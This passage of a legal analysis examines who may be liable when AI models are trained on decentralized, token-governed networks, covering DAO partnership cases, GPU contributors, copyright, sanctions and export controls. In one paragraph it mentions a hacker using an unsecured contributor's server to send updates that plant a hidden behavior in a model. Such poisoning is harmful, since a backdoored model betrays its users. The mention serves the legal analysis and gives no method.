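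The Wyoming and Marshall Islands forms make token holders members of an entity, and the entity's limited liability covers them. A foundation has no such members, so its token holders are protected only if the foundation, rather than the holders, actually carries on the business. In the Lido case, the founders had incorporated several entities to run a website, but those entities stated in their own documents that they did not control Lido. When Dolphin cited the entities as evidence against a partnership, Chhabria found that they supported the existence of one.

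A training collective could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a foundation holds the trademark and pays for the website, while token holders vote on the data, the budget and the release. The foundation's legal documents would protect it, but the token holders might still be partners in the activities the foundation had disclaimed.

A legal wrapper does not stop a claimant from suing in another country. Dfinity is a Swiss nonprofit whose governance tokens led to a class action in California. The foundation won, and an appeals court affirmed the result on January 30, 2026, according to *Dfinity’s Appellate Win Affirming Summary Judgment in Securities Class Action* (2026) by Cravath, which represented Dfinity. The foundation still had to defend itself in San Mateo County.

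A wrapper also protects members only from liability for what other members did, not for their own wrongdoing. A maintainer who carelessly published a dangerous model could be personally liable even as a member of an LLC, just as a delivery company's driver is liable for a crash they carelessly cause.

### Applying the partnership test to a training run

A foundation-and-token training run might have no effective legal wrapper, tokens that carry votes, a treasury that pays for the work, and a plan to charge for use of the finished model. Its token holders would be partners only if they met every part of California's definition of a partnership.

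The group in this example is probably running a business, because it hires developers, pays contributors and expects customers, much as Lido did. Volunteers who train one model and give it away would have a good argument that they run no business. They might still be an unincorporated association, but if its treasury were empty, a claimant would have little to collect.

**Is it for profit?** Lido had never paid its earnings to token holders, but Chhabria thought it enough that the founders allegedly planned to. A collective that intended to sell access to its model would meet the same standard. The question is harder when a group publishes its weights for free while its members hope the token will rise in value. Covenant-72B, with its free weights and tradable reward tokens, came close to this. A court might call such a group a business whose product is the token, or it might equally decide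 that the holders were each speculating on their own account.

**Are the token holders co-owners?** Published weights are an odd thing to own, since anyone can copy them. But the holders could still jointly own the treasury or a right to the network's future income. Pluralis says it wants "the collective" to own its models. If it did this without a legal wrapper, claimants would have an unusually clear argument that the holders are co-owners.

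Contributors are in a different position from holders. California law presumes that someone who receives a share of a business's profits is a partner, unless the share is payment for services as a contractor or employee. Someone who runs a node and earns a set reward for each accepted update looks like a contractor. Teutonic's contributors compete to replace one another's models, which hardly resembles carrying on a business together. Whether lending hardware creates liability without a partnership is a separate question.

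Voting is stronger evidence of control than validating. A firm that holds 10% of the tokens and uses them to choose the training data would closely resemble Paradigm in the Lido case. Someone who buys tokens and never votes would be closer to Robot Ventures, though Burns's broader view in *Sarcuni* could still make them liable.

A validator in a run like Covenant-72B decides which updates enter the model, but does so by running the coordinator's software and applying a fixed formula. Lido's validators also did the network's central technical work and kept a share of the rewards, but Samuels did not sue them as partners. He sued the investors who could use their tokens to choose the validators. By the same logic, the people who write the scoring formula, or hold the keys that can change it, are better candidates for liability as partners than the validators who apply it.

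On this reasoning, the likely partners in a token-funded run are its founders, its keyholders and a few large, active investors. This group is much smaller than the hundreds of contributors, and easier to find because large investors tend to announce their investments.

### Token holders and Delaware shareholders

Shareholders in a Delaware corporation are far safer. They can elect directors, vote on mergers and criticize management without becoming liable for the company's debts. Courts set this protection aside only in unusual cases, such as when an owner uses the company as a front for fraud.

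Suppose an investor pays $5 million for 10% of a group that trains a model, and the investor votes regularly. The group later loses a lawsuit for $50 million and has $2 million left.

| Form of the group | The most the investor could lose |
|---|---|
| Delaware corporation | The $5 million investment |
| Unincorporated nonprofit association | Usually the $5 million paid for the tokens |
| General partnership | The $5 million, plus up to $48 million of the judgment |

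In the partnership, the investor could ask the other partners to contribute, but anonymous ones would be hard to find.

Nous Research is a Delaware corporation whose investors include Paradigm and Robot Ventures, two of the firms Samuels sued. If Nous lost a lawsuit over Hermes 4.3, these firms could lose what they had invested, but ordinarily nothing more. If Nous handed its Psyche network to a DAO without a legal wrapper, and the same firms held the DAO's tokens and voted on what to train, they might be partners in the DAO. In that case, decentralizing the project would have increased their personal risk. bZeroX's founders handed their project to a DAO in much the same way, hoping to avoid regulation, and this gave their opponents an argument for unlimited liability.

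### Financial losses and harm caused by a model

All of these claims were about money or trading rules. A claim over harm done by a model would differ in several ways, one of which helps the claimant. In California, people who negligently cause purely financial loss are usually not liable unless they had a special relationship with the victim. Burns had to apply a six-factor test to find one between the DAO and its users. A claim for physical injury requires no such relationship, because people owe a general duty to take care not to injure others.

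Almost everything else would be harder to prove. The CFTC and Samuels relied on statutes that required registration, so neither had to show that anyone had been careless. Someone hurt by a model would have to show what a careful developer would have done differently, and that it would have prevented the injury. If a criminal had used the model, the developers would argue, as in *Risley*, that the criminal was responsible. A criminal also caused the losses in *Sarcuni*, but the victims had deposited their money with software whose operators had promised to keep it safe.

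A person who joins a California partnership isn't personally liable for obligations it took on earlier, but it can be unclear when an obligation arose. Suppose a collective releases a model in January, an investor buys tokens and starts voting in June, and somebody uses the model in an attack in December. The investor would argue that the obligation dates from the release, and the victim would argue that it arose only with the injury. None of the DAO cases settles this, because they involved platforms that operate continuously, whereas a model can do damage years after its developers have finished with it.

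The remedies would differ too. Orrick could order Ooki DAO's website offline because people needed the site to reach the trading platform. A similar order against a training collective would not affect copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

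## Whether a person who lends a GPU can be held liable

A contributor who holds no tokens and casts no votes is unlikely to be a partner in a collective, but a claimant could still argue that lending the hardware was itself a legal wrong. The hardware is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI training. No known case concerns a GPU contributor to an AI training run, so the best guide is how courts have treated suppliers of guns, drugs, internet access and, in one case, chips for a chatbot.

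Three imaginary contributors to real runs show how much the answer can vary.

| Contributor | What it supplies | What it knows about the run | Share of the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student, unpaid | One gaming card for 10 of Pluralis-8B's 40 days | What the project's website explains | 0.18% |
| A firm paid in tokens | An eight-chip server for all of Covenant-72B | The same, plus the code it runs | 5.9% |
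| A cloud company | Five such servers, rented to separate customers | Nothing | 30% |

The student's share assumes a card as fast as the average contributor's node, which supplied 290 of the run's 39,749 trillion operations per second:

290 ÷ 39,749 × 10 ÷ 40 ≈ 0.18%

The Covenant-72B training run accepted an average of 16.9 nodes per round, so a node accepted in every round would have done about 5.9% of the work, and five such nodes about 29.6%. Most contributors did less. At least 70 took part, so the average share was at most about 1.4%.

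### Negligence and the many-hands problem

A negligence claim requires a duty to take care, a careless act, and harm caused by that act. The duty covers physical injury, but it usually covers purely financial loss only when the two parties have a special relationship. A fraud victim in California would probably fail to establish a duty, because the victim has no such relationship with the GPU's owner.

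Control over the risk also matters. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida found that the defendants owed a duty of care because they had released the chatbot and could control the resulting risk, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, which criticizes the ruling. The student doesn't choose the training data, test the model or decide whether to publish it, and can only switch off the card.

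Anyone can foresee that some fraudster will use a general-purpose language model, but the same is true of a laptop. The danger would be much more specific if a coordinator announced that it was training a model to write malware. The student and the firm could both read that announcement, and a court would probably expect more of the firm because it is running a business. The cloud company would have no reason to see the announcement unless someone warned it.

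A contributor might also carelessly leave its server unprotected, allowing a hacker to use it to send updates that plant a hidden behavior in the model. A victim of that behavior could point to a specific contributor and its mistake, which would make the claim much easier to prove.

Otherwise, causation is a serious obstacle to liability. Under the usual test, an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. Training Pluralis-8B without the student's card would have taken less than two hours longer. Lidin and colleagues kept slightly more nodes active than Covenant-72B could use, so that a spare could quickly replace any node that dropped out. Covenant-72B would probably have been much the same if the firm had never joined.

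Every contributor could make this argument, and if courts always accepted it, nobody would count as a cause of the harmful model. Courts have faced the same problem with factories that each put a little waste into a river. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, treats each polluter as a cause if the combined waste was enough to do the damage, but it excludes trivial contributions. The student's 0.18% looks trivial, the firm's 5.9% may not be, and the cloud company's 30% clearly isn't. The cloud company's better defense is that it had no reason to think it was doing anything dangerous.

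Courts could also divide the damages. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken a harmful pregnancy drug could not identify which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court allowed them to recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. If a model caused $10 million of damage, then under the same method the student would owe about $18,000, the firm $590,000 and the cloud company $3 million. Under joint and several liability, any of them might owe the full $10 million, although many American states now limit that rule.

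*Sindell* fits a training run poorly, because the drug companies in that case each sold a complete harmful product. A contributor only supplies computing for a product that someone else designs, and in a company-led run the victim can sue the company. A leaderless run would give courts more reason to consider dividing damages among the contributors, but the victim would still have to show that they had been careless.

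### Aiding and abetting

A person who helps someone else commit a wrong can be liable for it, but normally only if they know about the wrong and give substantial assistance. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State (ISIS) attack on a Turkish nightclub sued Facebook, Google and Twitter for letting the group recruit and raise money on their platforms. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. According to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court defined aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing".

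The court applied the same approach in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), where Mexico argued that American gun manufacturers had helped dealers sell weapons illegally to traffickers for drug cartels. According to the opinion, much of which is reproduced in the Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), an ordinary merchant who knows that some customers will misuse a product is not liable for their crimes unless the merchant also promotes the crime. Failing to prevent a wrong is rarely enough for liability either. The manufacturers also sold only to independent distributors, not directly to the dealers.

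Contributors are often just as far from any crime. They supply computing power to a coordinator, which publishes a model that a criminal may later download. None of the three contributors in the table would likely qualify as an accomplice on those facts.

The result could change if a contributor learned of a specific wrong and kept helping. The Supreme Court contrasted the gun case with *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a mail-order pharmacy supplied a small-town doctor who was illegally distributing morphine. The doctor bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine as an average doctor needed. The pharmacy gave him special discounts for his largest orders, even though the authorities had warned it that it was supplying lawbreakers. A firm would be in a similar position if police told it that a training run was building malware for a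 criminal group and it then added servers in return for extra tokens.

The closest case to a claim over lent GPUs is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), in which the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed an aiding and abetting claim against Google to proceed. Google provided cloud services, including GPUs and its own AI chips, to Character Technologies, a startup founded by former Google engineers. Garcia alleged that Google's internal research had identified the dangers of the earlier model behind the startup's chatbot, and that the chatbot could not have existed without Google's chips. The judge distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh* because Google had allegedly adapted its services to the startup's needs, whereas Twitter had treated ISIS like any other user.

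NetChoice (2025), a trade association of internet companies, and another industry group supported Google's request for an immediate appeal. They argued that liability for providing cloud services conflicted with *Taamneh*. Two weeks after the Florida order, the Supreme Court decided *Smith & Wesson*, which strengthened their argument. But the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026), so no appeals court ruled on the argument.

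Even if the order was right, it relied on much more than the chips. The student has no internal research showing that the model is dangerous, and the cloud company in the example rents the same servers to everyone. A company that had built a special cluster for a collective, invested in the collective and seen its failed safety tests would face a greater risk of liability.

Some hosts know what their customers are doing. *Pluralis Node0-7.5B*, a guide from the GPU rental platform Spheron, explains how to rent a machine and connect it to an earlier Pluralis run. Spheron therefore can't easily claim that it didn't know about the project, but it could know that customers are training a language model without knowing that anyone is committing a wrong.

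### Product liability

Product liability can apply even when nobody was careless. Under the American rule the Florida judge applied, the maker of a component is liable for harm caused by the finished product if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the product's design and the integration created a defect that caused the harm.

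A GPU that calculates correctly is not defective, and a contributor who runs the coordinator's program unchanged does not design anything. A claimant might have a stronger case by treating the contributor's update, rather than the GPU, as the component. That argument would be strongest against someone who deliberately sent a harmful update.

Garcia's component claim against Google also survived, but the alleged components were Google's models and other technology, not its chips. The judge treated the chips as evidence that Google had helped build those models into the chatbot. She cited an earlier case in which a company had worked with the carmaker Saturn on the design of its seats but did not count as a substantial participant in integrating them. The student and the firm do far less than that company did.

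The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will extend liability without fault to software, including AI systems, that reaches the market or enters service after December 8, 2026. Covenant-72B and the Pluralis models came out too early to be covered. By September 2026, three member states had finished writing the directive into national law and twelve more had drafts, according to Baird (2026). In a country that misses the deadline for doing so, an injured person cannot rely on the directive against a private defendant.

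The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover financial loss alone, so most fraud victims could not claim under it. If a model is defective, its manufacturer remains fully liable even when a criminal's act also contributed to the damage.

A contributor is unlikely to be the manufacturer, since the coordinator develops the model and publishes it under its own name. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, and the directive counts intangible items as components. Whether a contribution qualifies depends on what the contributor supplies:

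- Lending hardware for training is a service. The directive excludes services unless a product needs them to perform one of its functions, and a finished model no longer needs the machines that trained it.
- A training update becomes part of the model, so a court could treat it as a component. The claimant would have to prove that this particular update was defective and made the whole model defective.
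- Running part of a finished model for its users looks more like a service the product needs. If Pluralis builds its planned paid network, each answer will pass through several contributors' machines. A contributor could reply that a node is replaceable because others hold the same part.

A component maker also has a defense if the defect came from the manufacturer's design or instructions. That would help the firm, whose server followed the instructions in Covenant AI's software. If the defense failed, the firm and the coordinator could each be liable to the victim for the whole loss, regardless of the firm's 5.9% share.

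The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Its preamble adds that contributing to such software does not count as putting it on the market. If a company builds the software into a commercial product, the company can be liable, but the original developers are not. Volunteers training a model to give away would have a good claim to this exception. The student might not, because the exception depends on whether the software is commercial, and an unpaid contributor can help train a model that a company sells.

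### Who copies the training data

Copyright may be the most immediate risk for some contributors, because copying can infringe even if the person doing it has no harmful purpose. In Covenant-72B, the nodes downloaded portions of the training data, called shards, and replaced them as they used them up. Most of the data was web text. A node that took part throughout processed

192 × 2,048 × 30 × 6,190 ≈ 73 billion tokens

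Covenant AI had already converted the text into numbers, but that probably makes no legal difference, since anyone with the same tokenizer can turn the numbers back into text.

The firm therefore made copies on its own disks. In the 2001 Napster case, an American appeals court held that people who downloaded songs without permission infringed the right to reproduce them, and that people who offered songs to others infringed the right to distribute them. The firm resembles the downloaders because it got the text from Covenant AI's storage and did not pass it on.

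A contributor's main defense to a copyright claim in the United States would be fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that training language models on books was fair use in the cases before them, but one held that keeping a library of pirated books was not. A contributor to a run whose data included pirated books would have a weaker defense, and would have to trust the coordinator to know what was in the data. American law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each registered work, though a court can award as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know the copying was illegal. For a shard of training data containing 1,000 such works, even the $200 minimum would total $200,000.

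The student probably copied no text. In the system Avraham and colleagues describe, contributors' machines ran the middle stages and handled only activations. Only the trainer programs and the first and last stages, which Pluralis ran itself, needed the tokens.

Contributors in DiLoCo-type runs face a further risk if weights contain copies of the training data, because each node holds the entire model. Courts disagree on whether weights contain such copies. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, while the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image generator did not store copies of the photographs used to train it. Holding the same weights might therefore create a copyright problem in Germany but not in England.

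Whether a cloud company is liable for copies its customers make depends partly on who legally made them. In 2008 a federal appeals court in New York held that the customers of a remote video recording service, not the company that owned the machines, made the recordings. Under that reasoning, a claimant suing a cloud company would have to show contributory infringement, which is liability for helping someone else infringe.

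The Supreme Court restricted such claims in *Cox v. Sony* on March 25, 2026. A jury had awarded record companies $1 billion because the internet provider Cox kept serving customers it knew were sharing pirated music. The court ruled for Cox. Its opinion, quoted by Kirkland & Ellis (2026), says a company is not liable for "merely providing a service to the general public", even if it knows that some customers will infringe. The company is liable only if it encourages the infringement or sells a service tailored to it. The rule on encouragement comes from the court's 2005 *Grokster* decision, which covered software distributed to promote infringement (summarized in Open Casebook).

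All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, objected to the majority's narrow rule. She believed other forms of liability for helping an infringer remained possible, as AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) explains.

After *Cox*, a company that rents out general-purpose GPUs is well protected against claims of contributory infringement. A coordinator whose software automatically downloaded a library of pirated books onto every node would be at much greater risk of liability. The decision does not protect a firm from claims over copies it made itself.

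The other possible basis is vicarious liability, which applies to someone who can supervise the infringement and profits directly from it (Duke Law, 2014). The student can't supervise anyone, and the firm has no control over other nodes. The cloud company can end a rental, but it charges the same hourly price whatever the customer does. An appeals court had earlier cleared Cox of vicarious liability for a similar reason: its customers paid a flat fee whether or not they infringed.

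### Tor relays and volunteer computing

Volunteers have lent computers to strangers' projects for decades. The Tor network hides its users' identities by passing their traffic through a series of volunteers' machines, called relays. The last relay, the exit relay, connects to the website the user is visiting, so its operator's internet address appears in the website's records.

Police have sometimes mistaken operators of Tor relays for the people using them. In 2017 Russian police arrested Dmitry Bogatov, a mathematics teacher, over online calls for unrest that someone else had sent through his exit relay. He spent months in jail and under house arrest before the authorities dropped the case. In 2014 an Austrian court convicted William Weber, another relay operator, of helping to distribute child abuse images. The evidence against him reportedly went beyond running a relay and included chat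 messages in which he had recommended anonymous hosting for such material.

A GPU contributor is less likely to attract this kind of attention, because a published model's output does not contain the addresses of the machines that trained it. However, American and EU laws protecting services that merely transmit other people's data may cover relays but probably not training nodes, because training nodes change the model.

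Volunteer computing projects such as Folding@home are technically closer to decentralized training. In the best-known prosecution in that field, prosecutors charged David McOwen, a system administrator at a college in the US state of Georgia, with computer theft and trespass for installing a volunteer code-breaking program on the college's computers without permission. The charges concerned his use of the computers, not the results of the computing. In 2002 he accepted probation and $2,100 in restitution. The student would take a similar risk by using a university's GPUs without asking.

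### What contributors agree to

The terms that contributors accept do little to clarify who bears these risks. Pluralis invites people to join with home GPUs, cloud instances and machines from rental marketplaces, but its introduction to Agora has no terms on warranties, indemnity or permitted uses of the model. Spheron's guide has none either, and Nous Research's terms of service leave out Psyche.

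Covenant AI published its model under an Apache License. The standard version permits any use, provides no warranty and excludes most liability for a "Contributor". Someone who lent a server might not count as one, because the license defines a contribution as a "work of authorship" submitted for inclusion, and it is doubtful that a list of numbers calculated by a program qualifies. A company that redistributes the model and offers its own warranty must indemnify the contributors for any liability that warranty creates, but the license provides no general indemnity.

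Cloud companies usually protect themselves better. Their standard terms commonly require customers to cover the cost of claims arising from the customers' use of the machines. If the student had rented a GPU from a cloud company instead of using a gaming card, the student could have to pay for a claim against the company.

None of these terms would stop an injured stranger from suing the student, the firm or the cloud company, and under the EU directive no contract can limit what a liable company owes that person.

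## Sanctions and export controls when anyone may join

An American coordinator can break the law by accepting help from the wrong person, even if the help is free and the model is harmless. Governments restrict dealings with certain countries, people and technologies, and a run open to strangers may not know which of its contributors those restrictions cover. They come in three kinds:

- Country sanctions ban most trade with a whole place, including trade in services. The main American examples are Cuba, Iran, North Korea and the Russian-occupied Ukrainian regions of Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk.
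- List-based sanctions freeze the property of named people and organizations and ban dealings with them, wherever they are. The American rules also cover any company that listed persons own 50% or more of, even if its own name is not on the list.
- Export controls restrict particular goods, software and technology, such as advanced chips. Whether an export needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

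The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers American sanctions, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers most export controls. The sanctions bind American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies formed under American law, and anyone in the United States. Foreigners who cause an American to break them can also be liable. A leaderless training run is not exempt, because the rules apply to each American who takes part.

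### Liability without knowledge

OFAC can fine someone who didn't know they were dealing with a sanctioned person, because civil liability is strict. Only a criminal conviction requires proof that the person broke the rules willfully. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty per violation of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most American sanctions, was the greater of $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction.

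Suppose an American coordinator pays a contributor $300 a week for ten weeks, then learns that the contributor lives in Tehran. The ten payments could be ten violations, with a maximum total penalty of about $3.8 million. OFAC's guidelines start much lower unless the conduct is egregious. If the coordinator reports itself, the starting point is half the value of the payments, or $1,500. If it doesn't, the starting point is $1,000 for each payment this small, or $10,000 in total.

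The best precedents are settlements with digital-asset firms that served users in embargoed places.

| Firm | Date | Where the users were | Apparent violations | Paid to OFAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitGo | December 2020 | Crimea, Cuba, Iran, Sudan, Syria | 183 | $98,830 |
| BitPay | February 2021 | The same places and North Korea | 2,102 | $507,375 |
| Bittrex | October 2022 | Crimea, Cuba, Iran, Sudan, Syria | 116,421 | $24.3 million |
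| Kraken | November 2022 | Iran | 826 | $362,159 |
| Binance | November 2023 | Several, including Iran | 1,667,153 | $968.6 million |

OFAC took action against BitGo even though the company's 183 transactions totaled only about $9,100. BitGo had recorded users' IP addresses for security purposes but had not used them for sanctions screening. Kraken checked customers' locations when they opened accounts but did not block later transactions from Iran. A coordinator that logs the IP address of every node, as Prime Intellect did in INTELLECT-2, holds the same kind of record, and OFAC could ask why the coordinator had not acted on it.

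These firms handled customers' money, which brings closer scrutiny than training a model does. No known OFAC settlement concerns an AI training run.

### Payments, donated computing and unfinished weights

Paying a contributor in an embargoed country is the clearest sanctions breach. OFAC treats payments in digital tokens like any other payments. When a blockchain issues the reward automatically, it is harder to say who paid, but a coordinator whose validator sets how much each node earns has at least helped arrange the payment.

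A collective that pays its contributors nothing can still violate sanctions. Orders against listed persons usually ban both providing goods or services to them and receiving any from them. The Iran regulations also ban importing services of Iranian origin, including those that a resident of Iran performs, so an American company that merges updates from a donated server in Tehran is probably importing a service. The company could argue that an update is only information, which the law restricts less. That argument would be more convincing for a file it had not requested than for work it had assigned, checked and used.

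In return, the coordinator also sends the contributor the training software and all or part of the unfinished weights. Sending these to an embargoed country could be an unlicensed export, and helping the contributor install the software could be a further service.

### The exemptions for published work

Open projects rely on two exemptions, one in sanctions law and one in export law. Both favor finished, public work over private collaboration.

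In 1988 Congress barred the president from using IEEPA to restrict trade in informational materials such as books and films, and in 1994 it widened the exemption. In 2020 two federal judges blocked parts of President Trump's ban on TikTok, partly because the videos its users shared were informational materials. Model weights are a list of numbers that anyone can download and study, so a publisher could argue that they qualify too. No court appears to have decided whether they do.

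OFAC reads the exemption narrowly. Under its rules, the exemption does not cover materials that are not "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, substantive changes to existing materials, or export-controlled software. In 2003 OFAC told the IEEE, an association of engineers, that American journals needed a license to edit papers from Iran. In April 2004 it decided that the IEEE's peer review and copyediting did not need a license. That December, after publishers sued, it issued a general license for most work with authors on books and articles. The license excludes software development services, and joint training is more like developing software than editing an article.

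The Commerce Department's export regulations do not cover unclassified technology and software once they are available to the public without restrictions on further sharing, except for some encryption software. Posting them on a public website is enough to qualify. The regulations also exempt technology that arises from fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no limits on doing so.

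Covenant-72B's finished weights therefore count as published, but a checkpoint that only the nodes can download probably does not. The research exemption might cover that checkpoint if the team had committed to releasing the results. The exemption would not help Pluralis much, because its business depends on keeping the full weights private. A run that published every checkpoint would have a strong position under export law, but sanctions could still bar it from accepting a contributor's work.

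To comply with US sanctions, Microsoft's GitHub cut off users in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria from private repositories and paid services in July 2019, but left public repositories available. In January 2021 it announced that OFAC had licensed it to restore full service in Iran, after about two years of effort. A training collective could apply for a license too, but a wait that long would outlast a run like Covenant-72B's, which took about three months.

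The second case involved named persons. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), removed about a dozen people with links to Russia from its list of maintainers, who review and accept other people's changes. He cited only "various compliance requirements", and many developers objected to the lack of explanation. James Bottomley, another senior developer, later wrote that the restriction applied to people whose employers were on OFAC's list or controlled by listed companies. Those removed could return if they documented that this did not apply to them. They could still download the kernel but had lost their formal role in developing it.

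### Tornado Cash and code that nobody controls

A leaderless collective might argue that sanctions can't apply to software without an owner. An American appeals court accepted a version of that argument in a case about Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer. Users deposited coins in a common pool and later withdrew the same amount to a different address, which hid the link between the deposit and the withdrawal. The pools were smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, and in 2020 the developers permanently gave up the ability to change the main ones.

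On August 8, 2022, OFAC sanctioned the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, saying that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. The listing covered the mixer's website and a set of blockchain addresses, and barred Americans from any dealings with Tornado Cash (Morgan Lewis, 2024). Six users sued in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, and a district judge in Texas ruled for the government in August 2023.

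The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision on November 26, 2024. IEEPA lets the president block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The judges reasoned that property is something a person can own and keep others from using. Nobody could delete the unchangeable contracts or stop anyone, including North Korea, from using them. The court therefore held that they were not "property" under the law, as Levin, McDonald and colleagues report in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*. It also rejected the Treasury's alternative arguments that they were services or contracts in the ordinary sense.

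The judges left open the possibility that a new law could cover such software. Dynamis LLP's *Decentralized Tech Triumph* quotes them as writing that "perhaps Congress will update IEEPA" to do so. The law firm BCLP points out that many DAOs retain some control over their networks, and thinks the judges' reasoning would not protect those DAOs.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on March 21, 2025. The next month, a federal district court held that the designation was unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

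Two of the people who built the software, however, were convicted of crimes. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted one developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. In New York, prosecutors charged a founder, Roman Storm, with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions, and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Judge Failla, who had dismissed the Uniswap case, presided over his trial. On August 6, 2025, the jury convicted him of the licensing charge, which carries up to five years in prison, and could not agree on the other two. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. In March 2026 prosecutors asked for a second trial on the undecided charges, to start that October.

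A ruling on another mixer may help the prosecution. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld Roman Sterlingov's conviction as the operator of Bitcoin Fog and found that his conduct had enough connection to the city for him to be tried there. But Bitcoin Fog took custody of its users' coins, and Storm's lawyers argued that Tornado Cash never did.

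*Van Loon* would not protect any decentralized run so far. Covenant AI changed its training schedule and the size of the shared update partway through, and Pluralis ran essential nodes itself. Even a leaderless run needs machines that someone owns and people to fix its code. Finished weights are closer to the software in *Van Loon*, since nobody can stop people from using copies they have downloaded, but a developer that publishes weights under a license presumably thinks it owns some rights in them. The ruling also binds only the federal courts of Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and it did not limit sanctions on the people who write or use the software.

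### Using advanced chips from abroad

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but for years it let Chinese companies rent the same chips in other countries. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export.

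A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, closes much of that gap. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center supplying "significant" computing power to a covered company. A company is covered if it or its parent company is headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. If a data center starts supplying such a company after receiving the chips, its owner or operator needs the license. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.

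Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. The measure multiplies a chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. For a B200 chip at 16-bit precision,

2,250 × 16 = 36,000

so the threshold is about 333 such chips. Covenant-72B's 160 chips add up to 5.8 million units, just under half of it. Pluralis-8B reached about 5%.

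Splitting the chips between sites does not necessarily keep a company below the threshold, because the rule adds up the chips in "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities connected to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a company in Beijing coordinated 50 European nodes with eight B200s each, the total would be 14.4 million units. A DiLoCo run would fit the description fairly well, because it copies the weights to every node and divides the text among them. But the nodes would have 50 separate owners, and a single server in an office is little like a data center. Each owner might also know where the coordinator was based without knowing how many other nodes had joined.

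The rule depends on who receives the computing power, so it does not target a Chinese firm that lends its own machines to an American run, though those machines may be subject to other conditions. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows case-by-case approval of some chip exports to China if, among other things, the recipient screens its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. A Chinese data center with such chips would have trouble meeting that condition if it lent them to a coordinator it could not identify.

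Location also affects how contributors obtain hardware. The November rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for U.S.-based companies that meet reporting requirements. This creates no new issue for a gamer using a card they already own, but a Malaysian firm buying an eight-chip server for a run like Covenant-72B could need American approval.

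### Model weights and the order to Anthropic

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration created an export control specifically for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* applied this control only to certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers had not published the weights. The government never enforced that rule, and a November 2026 rule repealed it.

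The US government can still restrict a particular model. On June 12, 2026, it ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It disagreed that this justified a recall, arguing that other public models could find the same software flaws, but it disabled both models for every customer. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the company could not check each user's nationality in real time.

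The order was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had often sent such letters about semiconductor exports to China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented. On June 18, members of Congress asked whether other frontier developers had received or would receive similar letters, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026).

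On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Four days later the department dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

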